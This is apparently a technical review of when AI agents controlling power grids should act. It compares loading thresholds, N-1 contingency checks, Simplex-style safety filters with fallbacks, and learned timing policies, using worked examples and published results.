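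Suppose every line has a limit of 100 MW. If two equal parallel lines carry 60 MW each and one fails, the other carries 60 + 1 × 60 = 120 MW, well over its limit. If three equal parallel lines carry 60 MW each and one fails, each of the others carries 60 + ½ × 60 = 90 MW, which is within the limit. Before the failure, the lines in both cases are loaded to 0.60 of their limit, so a threshold gate classifies both cases as safe.

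A gate can also make the reverse error. Suppose a line carries 96 MW, and the worst outage elsewhere would add 5% of a 60 MW flow, bringing it to 99 MW. If losing the line itself would overload nothing either, the grid is N-1 secure, but a gate with a threshold of 0.95 still calls the agent.

| Case | Highest loading now | Highest loading after one outage | Gate with a 0.95 threshold | N-1 gate |
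| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two parallel lines at 60 MW | 0.60 | 1.20 | Does nothing | Calls the agent |
| Three parallel lines at 60 MW | 0.60 | 0.90 | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| One line at 96 MW, little affected by outages | 0.96 | 0.99 | Calls the agent | Does nothing |

For n identical parallel lines, losing one multiplies the loading of the others by n ÷ (n − 1), so the highest secure loading is (n − 1) ÷ n. That is 0.50 for two lines, 0.67 for three and 0.90 for ten, so no single loading threshold works for all three cases. A threshold low enough to protect a pair of lines would call the agent almost constantly on a grid with many parallel paths.

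The last case also shows a weakness of the N-1 gate. At 96 MW, the line would overload if demand rose by 5%, even without an outage. A sensible N-1 gate would therefore need its own safety margin or a forecast of demand.

### An agent that looks for secure layouts

*Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, by de Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova, provides the clearest test of N-1 checks in topology control. It compares two rule-based experts on a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines, five generators and 11 consumers. The experiments used about 1,000 four-week scenarios, split into single days that each began with the original layout.

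The simpler of the two is a greedy agent:

1. If the maximum loading is below 0.97, it does nothing.
2. Otherwise, it simulates every available action and takes the one that gives the lowest maximum loading.

The N-1 agent has the same gate but chooses differently:

1. If the maximum loading is below 0.97, it does nothing.
2. Otherwise, it simulates every action and keeps those that bring the maximum loading below 1.0.
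3. For each action it has kept, it simulates the loss of each line on a list, one at a time, and notes the highest loading that results. This is the action's N-1 loading. If an outage would end in a blackout, the N-1 loading is infinite.
4. It takes the action with the lowest N-1 loading.
5. If it has kept no action, or if every N-1 loading is infinite, it chooses as the greedy agent would.

The team tested both agents without outages and then with an opponent that disconnected a random line for four hours, twice a day:

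| | Do nothing | Greedy agent | N-1 agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Days completed, no outages | 59.80% | 99.73% | 100% |
| Days completed, unplanned outages | 46.57% | 81.79% | 92.39% |
| Actions taken, no outages | none | 25,843 | 51,716 |
| Share of actions followed by another action | – | 7.5% | 36.4% |
| Mean decision time | – | 0.68 seconds | 4.7 seconds |

The N-1 agent cut the share of failed days from 18.2% to 7.6% when there were outages, though there was little left to improve without them. During an outage the greedy agent took over from the N-1 agent, so both competitors followed the same rule. The difference must therefore come mostly from the layouts the N-1 agent had put in place before the line went out, which is good evidence that preparation helps.

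This evidence covers only a favourable set of outages, though. The opponent could disconnect just six of the 20 lines, and the team had picked lines whose loss the greedy agent could usually handle. A storm might also disconnect any of the other 14.

The N-1 agent took twice as many actions as the greedy agent, but it still acted in fewer than one in a hundred of the scenarios' roughly 8 million five-minute steps. De Jong and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' objectives. The greedy agent lowers the maximum loading as far as it can, which usually closes the gate. The N-1 agent often picks a layout that would withstand an outage better but leaves the present loading above 0.97. The gate checks only the present loading, so it activates the agent again five minutes later.

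### Would contingencies open the gate?

The N-1 agent still uses the loading threshold as its gate, so it would do nothing on the two parallel lines at 60 MW. De Jong and colleagues therefore provide evidence for using the N-1 criterion to choose an action, but they didn't test it as a definition of the safe state.

A gate that did use it would need only one change:

> hₜ = 1 if the N-1 loading at time t is at least δ; otherwise hₜ = 0

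None of four recent designs has a contingency gate. The 2025 agents from de Mol and colleagues and from *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control*, and the 2026 agent from Dogoulis and Cordy, all keep the loading gate. The 2026 controller from Krame Kadurha and colleagues comes closest to a contingency gate, but it looks ahead only to announced outages. Another agent may have such a gate, but its absence from these four is odd because the field's stated aim is to help operators who must run the contingency check every 15 or 30 minutes.

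The competitions may be part of the reason, because they score survival and cost. An agent that leaves the grid insecure for a whole afternoon loses no points if the opponent does not attack.

### Using the criterion to limit the choice of actions

Researchers have also used N-1 security to decide which actions an agent may consider. De Mol and colleagues removed every substation arrangement in which a busbar has exactly one line. If that line failed, any generator or consumer on the busbar would lose its connection, and the simulation would end.

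A substation with four lines and one factory has 2⁴ = 16 distinct arrangements on two busbars. One leaves the factory alone on a busbar, which is useless, so 15 remain. Another eight have only one line on a busbar, with or without the factory. Removing those leaves seven: everything together on one busbar, and the three ways of pairing the lines, each with two possible places for the factory. A substation with three lines can't be split under this rule, because one side would always have a single line.

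On the 14-substation grid, the rule reduces the number of actions the agent has to search from 178 to 73, and the number of topologies from about 390 billion to about 330,000. The team applied the rule once in advance, so it adds no computation while the grid is running.

De Mol and colleagues call this structural N-1 security, and it is much weaker than the operators' criterion. It guarantees that a single line failure won't cut anything off directly, but it doesn't check the loadings afterwards. The two parallel lines at 60 MW would pass because the city keeps one line after the outage, even though that line would be at 120% of its limit. Keeping everything connected is not enough to survive repeated outages. The team's greedy agent survived 96% of the time steps on this grid without an opponent, but only 7.7% with one.

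### Checking only the best candidates

*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* tests a version of the N-1 search that needs less computation than the full one. A neural network ranks 2,030 possible actions on a grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. An N-1 variant of the agent simulates the ten highest-ranked actions, each with and without the failure of a single line, and picks the one with the lowest loading in the worst case. If all ten would lead to an overload after some outage, it picks the one with the lowest loading while all lines are in service.

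Checking 185 outages for ten actions takes 1,850 simulations, while checking them for the whole list of actions takes more than 375,000.

The benefit is less certain. On the competition's scale, doing nothing scores 0 and completing every week scores 80. With the N-1 check, the mean score rose from 43.84 to 44.43, but the median fell slightly, from 43.96 to 43.49. Both versions' scores had a standard deviation of more than three points across the 20 random seeds, so the 0.6-point gain in the mean could easily be chance. One measure of survival time improved more clearly, from 1,479 to 1,566 steps out of 2,016, or by about seven hours. The team ran significance tests of the N-1 variant against four other agents, but not against the same agent without the check.

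This effect is small compared with the gain of more than ten points in days completed that de Jong and colleagues found. The grids, opponents and scores differ, so the two results don't contradict each other. The effect may be small because ten candidates are too few to include the most robust layout. Or the neural network may already rank robust actions highly, because its training rewarded actions that work in many situations, which would leave less for the outage check to add.

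### Is it too slow?

The usual objection to N-1 checks is computing time. The N-1 agent needs 4.7 seconds, seven times as long as the greedy agent. The gap would widen on a larger grid, because the number of simulations grows with the number of actions times the number of lines.

A gate needs less computation than choosing an action does, because it has to test only one option, doing nothing. This test takes up to 20 outage simulations per step on the 14-substation grid and up to 186 on the 118-substation grid. A five-minute step leaves ample time for either, and European operators already run such an analysis four times an hour on much larger networks.

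The amount of computation becomes a serious problem during training. Simulating 20 outages at each of the 8 million steps in de Jong and colleagues' scenarios would take about 160 million simulations, not counting any used to compare actions. A loading gate avoids nearly all of these simulations because it needs only a reading from each line.

Researchers have two ways to reduce the computing time. One is to let a neural network choose most of the actions. De Jong and colleagues trained a network on their experts' decisions and combined it with the N-1 agent. When the maximum loading is above 0.97, the network proposes an action and the program checks it with one simulation. The full N-1 search runs only when the maximum loading is above 1.0. This hybrid completed 95.17% of days with unplanned outages, more than the N-1 agent itself, and took 0.09 seconds per decision instead of 4.7. The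 team was surprised that imitation could outperform the original. They suspect that the network selects sturdier layouts because it favors common actions, and an action that is best in many situations is probably robust.

The other is to screen outages with the distribution factors. Once a program has the factors, each pair of lines needs one multiplication and one addition. A grid with 186 lines has about 34,000 pairs, which a computer handles in a fraction of a second. The factors change whenever the agent splits a substation, so the program must recalculate them after each action. A gate could run a full simulation only for the outages that the formula puts close to a limit, in the same way that the 2026 controller of Krame Kadurha and colleagues screens actions.

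Fast overload screening misses the quickest failures, which are a large part of the operators' case. The linear formula leaves out voltage, and it gives the flows after the grid has settled, not what happens in the seconds before. NERC's rules also cover voltage and stability after a contingency, and they let operators rely on stability limits that engineers have calculated in advance. A gate could compare flows with such limits, but the agents discussed here have been trained and tested only on simulations that leave these effects out.

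### Outages that nothing can survive

The test grids cannot always be made secure, although the N-1 criterion assumes that they can. With certain lines out of service, the greedy agent of de Jong and colleagues failed on almost every day, so they left those lines off the list of outages. For the 118-substation grid, *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* leaves out line 93, whose loss sets off a cascade within three steps whatever the agent does.

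Leaving line 93 off the list is reasonable for an agent that compares actions, because an outage that causes a blackout under every action can't help it choose between them. But a gate that leaves the line off will report "safe" for a grid that one failure would black out. If the line is on the list, the grid never counts as secure, so the gate calls the agent at every step and serves no purpose.

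A possible compromise is to keep such lines on a separate list that alerts the operator without calling the agent. The agent can't do anything about them, but somebody planning a new line or a change in generation can.

Part of the difficulty comes from the simulator. In Grid2Op, cutting off a single consumer ends the episode, so an outage in one village counts as a total failure. European operators, by contrast, don't have to meet the N-1 criterion when the consequences are local and within their own area, unless their country has decided otherwise. They are also exempt during switching and while they prepare and carry out remedial action.

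### More than one failure

A grid that survives any single failure may still collapse after two. Checking every pair of lines on the 118-substation grid would take 17,205 simulations, and most pairs are very unlikely to fail together. European law therefore sorts contingencies by cause. Losing one element is an ordinary contingency. Losing several elements to a common cause, such as two circuits on the same towers, is exceptional, and operators must add it to their contingency list when the weather or operating conditions make it much more likely. Losing several at once without a common cause is out of range. A contingency gate could follow the same approach and check more contingencies during a storm.

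The law also covers successive failures. After a line goes out, the operator must return the grid to the normal state as soon as possible, and the damaged grid becomes the new starting point for the N-1 criterion. The N-1 agent of de Jong and colleagues instead hands over to the greedy agent as soon as an unplanned outage begins and checks for further outages only after the line has returned, although on a real grid another failure is most dangerous in the hours after the first. This did not hurt the agent in their tests because the opponent never took out a second line during the four-hour outage.

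## The third view: safe means a known fallback can still keep the system within limits

The N-1 criterion covers one danger to a system that is within its limits, the sudden loss of a component. Control theorists have a more general worry. Even when nothing breaks, an action that violates no limit now can lead to a state from which no later action can prevent a failure. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. *The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) gives the example of a drone that hasn't hit anything yet but is flying towards an obstacle too fast to avoid it. On this view, a state is safe only if a known controller, the fallback, could take over and keep the system within its limits from then on.

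### A tank that is lost before it is full

Suppose a water tank has a limit of 10 m and the inflow raises the level by 0.5 m per time step. A pump can stop the rise, but it takes four steps to start. The level rises by 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 m in that time, so the operator must start the pump before the level passes 8.0 m.

| Level now | Within the limit? | Peak if the pump starts up now | Can the pump still save the tank? | Gate set at 90% of the limit |
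| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7.5 m | Yes | 9.5 m | Yes | Does nothing |
| 8.0 m | Yes | 10.0 m | Yes, just | Does nothing |
| 8.5 m | Yes | 10.5 m | No | Does nothing |
| 9.0 m | Yes | 11.0 m | No | Starts the pump |

At 8.5 m the tank is well within its limit, but it is already certain to overflow. A gate set at 90% starts the pump two steps too late.

A gate set at 80% would work, but only for this pump and this inflow. With a pump that starts in two steps, the operator could wait until 9.0 m. If a storm could raise the inflow to 0.75 m per step, the deadline would be 7.0 m. The level alone isn't enough to judge the state, either. A tank at 9.5 m is safe with the pump running and lost with the pump off. If the pump needs k more steps before it runs, the tank is recoverable as long as

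> level + 0.5 × k ≤ 10

On a grid, the equivalent of the pump might be a power plant that needs 20 minutes to change its output enough to relieve a line. If the line's loading climbs by 0.03 every five minutes, the operator must give the order by the time it reaches 0.88 to keep it from exceeding 1.00. With a gate threshold of 0.95, the loading would reach 1.07 before the plant had fully responded. Switching inside a substation takes effect within one step, so a late gate does less harm when a good topology action is available.

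### The recoverable set

Let f(x, u, d) be the next state of the system when it is in state x, the controller takes action u and the disturbance is d. Hsu and colleagues call a set of states Ω controlled-invariant if there is some policy π that never lets the system leave it:

> for every x in Ω and every disturbance d under consideration, f(x, π(x), d) is also in Ω

If Ω contains no failed states, it is a safe set. The largest safe set, also called the viability kernel, contains every state from which some controller could prevent a failure.

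A designer usually has one particular fallback rather than every possible controller. For that case, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, define the recoverable set:

> R = all states from which the fallback keeps the system within its limits for a time T and has brought it into S₀ at the end of that time

S₀ is a smaller set of states in which the fallback can hold the system indefinitely. For the tank, S₀ is every state with the pump running and the level at or below 10 m, and T is four steps. If a four-step simulation of the fallback stays within limits and ends in S₀, the fallback can keep the system within limits indefinitely. If the simulation stays within limits but doesn't reach S₀, the system could still exceed them at the fifth step.

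A gate based on this definition would use the following rule:

> hₜ = 0 if the system would still be in R after one more step of doing nothing; otherwise hₜ = 1

At 8.0 m the tank is still recoverable, but after one idle step it will be at 8.5 m and no longer recoverable. A gate that tested only the present state would wait at 8.0 m and miss the last chance to recover the tank.

None of the grid gates described so far works this way, although the N-1 criterion partly tests recoverability when it allows for remedial action after an outage.

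### Simplex and safety filters

Engineers first used this idea to get useful work out of software they couldn't verify. Crenshaw (2008) traces it to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, which described switching between a high-assurance controller and a high-performance one. Sha explains the idea with a sorting example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. Suppose a team has proved a slow sorting program correct but can't do the same for a fast one. The fast program is allowed to rearrange the list but not alter its contents, and a simple check tests whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is always correct and usually arrives quickly.

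A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's Simplex architecture instead allows the complex controller's command if the simple controller could still stabilise the system afterwards. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a new, complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws from the 747, in service for over 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Yang, Islam and colleagues call that range the recoverable region in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, and use mathematical proofs of safety to find it.

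Safety filters are a broader family built on the same principle. Each monitors the actions that a controller proposes and changes those that would endanger the system. Hsu and colleagues show that every such filter can be viewed as relying on a fallback, even if the fallback never has to act. One of the simplest, model predictive shielding, works like this:

1. The learned controller proposes an action.
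2. The filter simulates that action for one step and the fallback from then on.
3. If the simulated path stays within limits and ends in S₀, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the fallback takes over.

The guarantee works by induction. When a proposal fails the test, the fallback has a verified path from the current state because the filter checked it one step earlier. This holds only if the system starts in a recoverable state and the simulation is accurate. If disturbances are uncertain but bounded, the filter has to simulate every state they could lead to.

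Kim and colleagues point out that this filter tests what would happen under the fallback rather than under continued learned control, so a poor fallback causes interventions even when the learned controller is doing well. A newer filter called gatekeeper reduces the problem by looking for the longest time the learned controller could continue before a switch to the fallback. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper lets the learned controller act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more.

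A filter that intervenes early can intervene less overall than one that waits until the last moment. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues simulated an upright pendulum receiving six seconds of commands that would have pushed it out of bounds. The practical filters had to keep correcting the commands, but an idealised filter, given all the commands in advance, overrode them only for the first 1.8 seconds. Grid operators don't have that foreknowledge, though a demand forecast gives them some of it.

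### Who is competent in an emergency

Simplex and the grid gate divide the work in opposite ways:

| | Simplex or safety filter | Grid gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Well inside the safe set | The learned controller acts | Nobody acts |
| At the edge | A simple fallback replaces the learned controller | The gate calls the learned agent |
| Trusted in an emergency | The simple controller | The learned agent |
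| What learning is for | Better performance on ordinary days | Remedies that simple rules don't find |

A Simplex designer assumes there is already a simple controller that works in an emergency. The learned controller can make mistakes as long as the simple one can still correct them. Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026), in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control*, argue for this arrangement because controllers built from data often lack formal guarantees. From their standpoint, the grid gate looks backwards because it gives an unverified controller sole control when a mistake is hardest to undo.

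The designer of a grid gate assumes that doing nothing is good enough on a calm grid and that the learned agent is the best controller available on a stressed one. There is a case for the second assumption. A 14-substation grid has hundreds of billions of topologies, nobody has a short, verified rule for picking one that relieves an overload, and the agent has trained mostly on stressed states. But the worst emergencies are rare, and the agent's training covers rare kinds of stress less well than common ones.

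The disagreement is about whether the grid has a dependable fallback. If the operator can always relieve a line by redispatch, the learned agent mainly saves money, and the safety filter's division of labour makes more sense. If redispatch is too slow or too limited, no simple controller can take over. The agent may then be the best option, but the gate that calls it can't guarantee that the grid will stay within limits.

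A designer with a fallback could combine the two arrangements:

1. If the system would still be recoverable after an idle step, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, call the learned agent and carry out its action if the system would be recoverable afterwards.
3. If the agent's action fails that test, use the fallback.

The agent can then try a remedy first, but only while the fallback can still keep the system within limits. In the tank, an agent called at 8.0 m might propose opening a small drain that slows the rise to 0.3 m per step. After one step the level would be 8.3 m with the pump still off. If the drain stayed open, there would still be time to start the pump, because 8.3 + 4 × 0.3 = 9.5 m. If the drain might jam shut, the level could reach 8.3 + 4 × 0.5 = 10.3 m, so the program would start the pump instead.

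### Cooling a data centre

By August 2018, Google had a learned controller running data centre cooling under the Simplex arrangement. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that an earlier system, from 2016, only made recommendations. Operators found that carrying these out took too much effort and supervision, so the new system controlled the cooling directly.

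Every five minutes, the same interval as in Grid2Op, the system took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use, and the program chose the action predicted to use the least energy within a set of safety constraints. It discarded any action in which it had low confidence. The building's control system then checked the chosen action against its own constraints before carrying it out. If the AI violated the safety constraints, control passed automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI control at any time and return to the conventional rules that had run such plants before.

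The system's energy savings over the historical baseline rose from 12% at the start to about 30% after nine months. Its designers gave up some savings for safety by keeping it within a narrower range of conditions than the equipment allowed. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the fallback took over, which leaves the system's safety less well documented than its savings.

Cooling suits this arrangement because the old rules were adequate but wasteful. The learned controller did better than them on ordinary days, for example by using winter weather to produce colder water. An agent that changes a grid's topology offers much less benefit on an ordinary day, and there are no equally well-tried fallback rules for congestion.

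### A shield that falls back on doing nothing

Two grid studies from 2026 put a filter after the learned controller. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, simulates each proposed action one step ahead. The implementation notes say that the shield vetoes any action predicted to push a line above 0.98 and substitutes the do-nothing action. (The main text gives a limit of 1.0 and a search for the nearest safe action instead.)

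Malik tested this on a 14-substation grid with forced line outages, in 20 episodes of up to 200 steps:

| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak loading | Average vetoes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned agent alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Learned agent with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level agent with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the simpler agent's survival time, likely in part because it blocked bad disconnections. According to the same notes, the only alternatives to doing nothing were to disconnect single lines, which usually weakens a stressed grid. Malik describes safety under the shield as an invariant that doesn't depend on the agent's quality, but an average peak loading of 1.14 contradicts that.

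The problem is that the shield replaces a vetoed action with doing nothing, without checking whether doing nothing is better. Suppose an outage leaves a line at 1.10, and the agent proposes an action that would bring it down to 1.00. The shield vetoes the action because 1.00 is above the 0.98 threshold, and the line stays at 1.10. Simulating doing nothing as well would show that the agent's action was better.

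The two-level agent did best and needed almost no vetoes, so good proposals seem to have mattered more than the shield. Malik didn't test an agent that never acts, which would have shown how much of the survival came from inaction alone. All four variants, including the two without a shield, lasted the full 200 steps on a larger grid, so that test can't show whether shielding improves survival.

### A safety stack with a conventional fallback

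*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) uses a more active fallback for a different task, keeping the grid's frequency close to 60 Hz. A neural network trained on simulated operating records sets the output of 48 generators on a model of the north-eastern North American grid. Its action then goes through two checks. The first estimates the flow on each line with a linear formula and takes about two milliseconds. The second simulates the frequency for one second and rejects the action if the frequency would fall below 59.4 Hz or change too quickly. If either check fails, a conventional frequency controller sets the generators instead.

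The stack intervened in 0.78% of steps under the conditions the network was trained for. Shamseldein then simulated the loss of each of the 20 most heavily used lines and the 20 largest generators. All 20 generator cases produced a result, with interventions in 0.8 to 1.0% of steps. Only one of the 20 line cases produced a result. In the other 19, the power-flow calculation failed to converge, meaning it never reached a consistent set of flows and voltages.

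The low intervention rate therefore covers only 21 of the 40 outages and almost none of the line outages, which matter most for congestion. Shamseldein attributes the 19 failed calculations to the solver and to a grid model that is hard to solve after topology changes. That may be right, but a calculation can also fail because the grid has no stable solution and its voltage would collapse. The 19 cases can't be counted as successes or failures of the controller.

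Another test varied the grid's inertia, the energy stored in spinning generators that slows changes in frequency. The network had been trained on a grid where 30% of the generators had lost most of their inertia. With the original inertia restored, the stack intervened in 99.9% of steps, so the conventional controller was running the grid almost alone. A Simplex system should behave this way when its learned part can't handle the conditions. The result is weaker evidence that the fallback is safe, because the simulation forces generation and demand to balance at every step, which keeps the frequency near 60 Hz under any controller.

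### When doing nothing is a safe fallback

For some systems, doing nothing is an excellent fallback. A robot in an unchanging room can avoid collisions forever by never moving, as Hsu and colleagues point out, though it would then do no useful work. Wabersich and colleagues note that S₀ can be any equilibrium within the limits, meaning a state that the system stays in under a constant input.

A power grid is rarely in equilibrium for long. Demand rises in the morning whether or not anybody acts, and an overloaded line trips if the overload lasts too long. Doing nothing is a safe fallback only if the grid would stay within its limits through the coming peak and any outage the designer wants to cover. The grid may meet that condition on a quiet night until dawn, but it already fails if a line is loaded to 1.10 times its limit.

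A gate's default action only has to be harmless for five minutes, after which another controller can still step in, whereas a fallback has to keep the system within limits until the danger is over. Malik's shield uses doing nothing as a fallback, in states where it may not be harmless even for five minutes. In the tank, waiting at 7.0 m is a good default, but waiting never works as a fallback while water is flowing in.

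### When the check returns no answer

Any gate that relies on a simulation will sometimes get no result, because the calculation fails or takes too long. As the European rule on failed contingency analysis suggests, the gate shouldn't count a missing result as safe.

Counting a failed simulation as unsafe isn't enough, because the gate would then call an agent whose proposals must be checked with the same broken simulator. The control literature has better options. Sha's sorting system sets a deadline and uses the simple program when time runs out. Hsu and colleagues note that a filter whose optimization finds no feasible plan can continue with the last plan that passed. Wabersich and colleagues describe softening the constraints, so that the optimization allows small violations at a high penalty and always has a solution. They warn that the system may then never return to the safe set.

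The last valid plan is a good first choice after a software fault, but a poor one after lightning trips a line, because the program made it for a grid that still had that line. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha raise this problem for Simplex in general in *RSimplex*, where they explain that a physical failure changes how the system behaves, so a fallback designed for the intact system may no longer work. A grid gate could prepare by storing a tested plan for each outage on its list. If the check fails and no line has tripped, the gate would use the last valid plan. If a line has tripped, it would use the plan for that outage. It should alert the operator in both cases, and if no stored plan fits, the operator has to decide.

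### Can anyone compute this for a large grid?

The standard objection is that recoverable sets are far too large to compute, which is true for exact methods. The usual technique divides each variable's range into small intervals and works out, for every combination, whether failure is avoidable. For the two-variable pendulum, Wabersich and colleagues used about 20,000 points, and the computation took roughly a minute on a laptop. With 100 intervals per variable, six variables give a trillion combinations. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables, and the grid in Shamseldein's study has around 700.

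However, a gate only has to check whether the state that an idle step would lead to is in the set, and it can do so by simulating the fallback from that state, without mapping any others. Suppose the fallback is redispatch and the designer wants it to bring the grid within an hour to a state it can hold. Simulating that hour takes 12 steps. Running them once with no outage and once for each of 186 possible line outages takes 12 × 187 = 2,244 simulations, about 20% more than the 1,850 that the N-1 variant in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* runs to compare ten actions.

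Other approximations reduce the number of false alarms or the computing time:

- A predictive filter searches for a rescue plan instead of testing a fixed one. In the pendulum example, planning 20 steps ahead recovered nearly the whole viability kernel, while planning two steps ahead recovered much less. The price was far more computation at every step.
- A barrier function describes the edge of a safe set with a formula, which is quick to evaluate. Finding a valid formula for a complex system is still difficult.
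- A neural network can learn to estimate which states are recoverable. The estimate has no guarantee, but a network can also learn the fallback itself, and a simulation can then check each rescue before the filter relies on it.

If the simulated fallback keeps the system within limits, the state is recoverable, provided that the model and the forecast are right. If the fallback fails, a better controller might still have succeeded, so the gate may call the agent too early but not too late.

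Simplifying the physics can produce the opposite error. Shamseldein's frequency check treats all 48 generators as one machine to save time, so it can't detect groups of generators in different regions swinging against each other and could approve an action that makes such a swing worse. Shamseldein plans to add a model with several machines, which would take longer to run.

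## The fourth view: the agent should learn when to act

In the first three views, a person fixes the boundary before the agent learns anything. Supporters of the fourth view doubt that anyone can place that boundary well. Whether to act at a line loading of 0.88 depends on whether demand is about to rise, which lines are due for maintenance, and whether the substation that could relieve the line is still locked after an earlier change. It also depends on the agent's skill, because a weak agent should act less often than a good one.

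The agent usually has most of this information already. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for grid agents, gives the agent the time step, the start and length of the next planned maintenance, and the waiting time left at each substation. A loading gate uses only one number and none of this information. The proposal is to let the agent learn when to act together with which action to take.

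### A charge for every action

An agent has little reason to hold back if acting carries no penalty. *Lazy-MDPs* (Jacq, Ferret and colleagues, 2022) adds one to an ordinary decision problem (a Markov decision process, or MDP). The agent gets a "lazy" action, which leaves the step to a default policy, and a fixed penalty η is subtracted from its reward whenever it picks any other action. On a grid, the default policy would be to do nothing.

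The rule for acting follows in two steps. Let Q(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, before the present charge. That later value already includes any charges the agent will pay in future. If d is the default action, then

> value of acting = highest Q(s, a) − η
>
> value of being lazy = Q(s, d)

The agent should act when the first is larger than the second, which means when

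> G(s) = highest Q(s, a) − Q(s, d) > η

Jacq and colleagues call G the lazy-gap. They prove that the best policy takes control exactly where the gap exceeds the charge.

Suppose a blackout counts as −100, nothing else is rewarded, and each action costs 3. At seven in the morning the busiest line is at 0.88 and demand is rising. If the agent splits a substation now, the expected value of the rest of the day is −1. If it waits, the expected value is −6, even allowing for what it could still do later. The gap is 5, so it acts and ends up with −1 − 3 = −4 instead of −6. Two other states show how this differs from a threshold:

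| State | Busiest line | Q of best action | Q of doing nothing | Gap | Lazy agent, charge 3 | Gate at 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 am, demand rising | 0.88 | −1 | −6 | 5 | Acts | Does nothing |
| 11 pm, demand falling | 0.88 | −0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| 6 pm, no action helps | 0.97 | −8 | −8 | 0 | Does nothing | Calls the agent |

The first two states have the same loading, so no loading threshold could separate them. In the third state, the grid is in danger but the agent can't improve it.

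An agent that waits can still act at the next step, five minutes later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the penalty for a split is 3 now and 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 at the next step. If the split would work equally well then and nothing could go wrong in between, the agent waits. It keeps waiting until the expected loss from the delay exceeds the 0.03 reduction in the penalty.

That risk depends on the outages in the training data. If either of the two parallel lines at 60 MW failed, the other would overload. Suppose one action could remove that danger for the afternoon. With a penalty of 3 for acting and 100 for a blackout, the agent acts only if the chance of losing a line that afternoon is above 3%. An N-1 gate would call the agent however small the chance. An agent trained against an opponent that cuts lines twice a day will prepare for outages more readily than real outage rates justify,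 and one trained without outages has no reason to prepare for them.

### What the lazy agents learned

Jacq and colleagues first tested the idea in small grid-shaped worlds where they could compute the exact answer. In one, the agent had to cross three rivers by slippery bridges. The default policy was perfect on land and random on the bridges, and falling in carried a penalty of 100. The agent took control only on the bridges, as the theory predicts.

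They then tested the approach on Atari games, with random button-pressing as the default. In Breakout, the agent took over just before the ball reached the paddle. In Gravitar, it scored almost as much as a standard agent while controlling fewer than 10% of the steps. In Zaxxon, it reached 80% of the standard score while controlling fewer than 30% of the steps. These averages come from only three training runs each, and random play is a very different default from leaving a power grid alone.

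The results depended heavily on the size of the penalty for taking control. In a puzzle with a key, a door, a treasure and a small distracting reward, an agent with no penalty settled for the small reward. With a penalty of 0.03 it found the treasure, and with 0.05 it never took control.

An optimal agent will never act if the penalty for acting is at least as large as the biggest gap found under the default policy alone. A grid designer could estimate this upper limit on the penalty by simulating a controller that never acts, but the limit doesn't determine which smaller penalty is right.

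### A separate policy for the timing

A lazy agent picks from one list that contains both the default and every real action. Mguni, Sootla and colleagues (2022), in *Timing is Everything*, split the decision in two. Their method, LICRA, trains one policy to decide whether to act and another to decide what to do:

1. The action policy proposes an action.
2. The timing policy switches it on or off.
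3. If the action is on, the agent carries it out and pays its cost. Otherwise, nothing happens and nothing is charged.

The agent learns both policies at the same time, and the cost can depend on the size of the action. The agent acts only when its best action, after subtracting the cost, is worth at least as much as waiting, which is essentially the lazy-gap rule. LICRA can also handle a fixed limit on the number of actions by adding the number remaining to the agent's input.

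The tests covered investment, driving and a simulated moon landing. The ordinary agents they compared it with could also choose to do nothing:

| Task | Ordinary agent (PPO) | LICRA with PPO | Ordinary agent (SAC) | LICRA with SAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment with a fee per trade | 19.60 | 26.40 | – | – |
| Motorway driving with costly acceleration | 0.24 | 2.63 | 0.37 | 1.75 |
| Moon landing with limited fuel | 49.77 | 58.84 | 61.20 | 98.03 |

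PPO and SAC are two widely used training algorithms. The scores are comparable only within a row. In another driving test, Mguni and colleagues raised the penalty for accelerating. The agent then reserved acceleration for the part of the road where driving too slowly carried the highest penalty. A grid agent should behave the same way when its actions are costly.

*Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (Mguni, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, MINT, which gives the timing policy a third choice. Its selector picks between inaction, an action with an immediate effect and an action whose effect persists. For a simulated diabetes patient, the choices are no insulin, fast-acting insulin and slow-acting insulin. MINT kept blood sugar in the healthy range 90.9% of the time, compared with 64.7% for an agent that had the same information and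 actions but no separate selector. In a stock-keeping task, MINT met all demand with about a quarter fewer orders than that agent. On a simulated running robot, the two scored about the same, but MINT used half as many actions.

Part of that saving may not carry over to grids. On the robot, the agent without a selector chose its actions as continuous quantities, which are almost never exactly zero, so it used both kinds of action at every step. A topology agent picks from a list that can include "do nothing". LICRA's investment test is a better guide because both agents chose from the same three options, including doing nothing. The separate timing policy still helped in that test.

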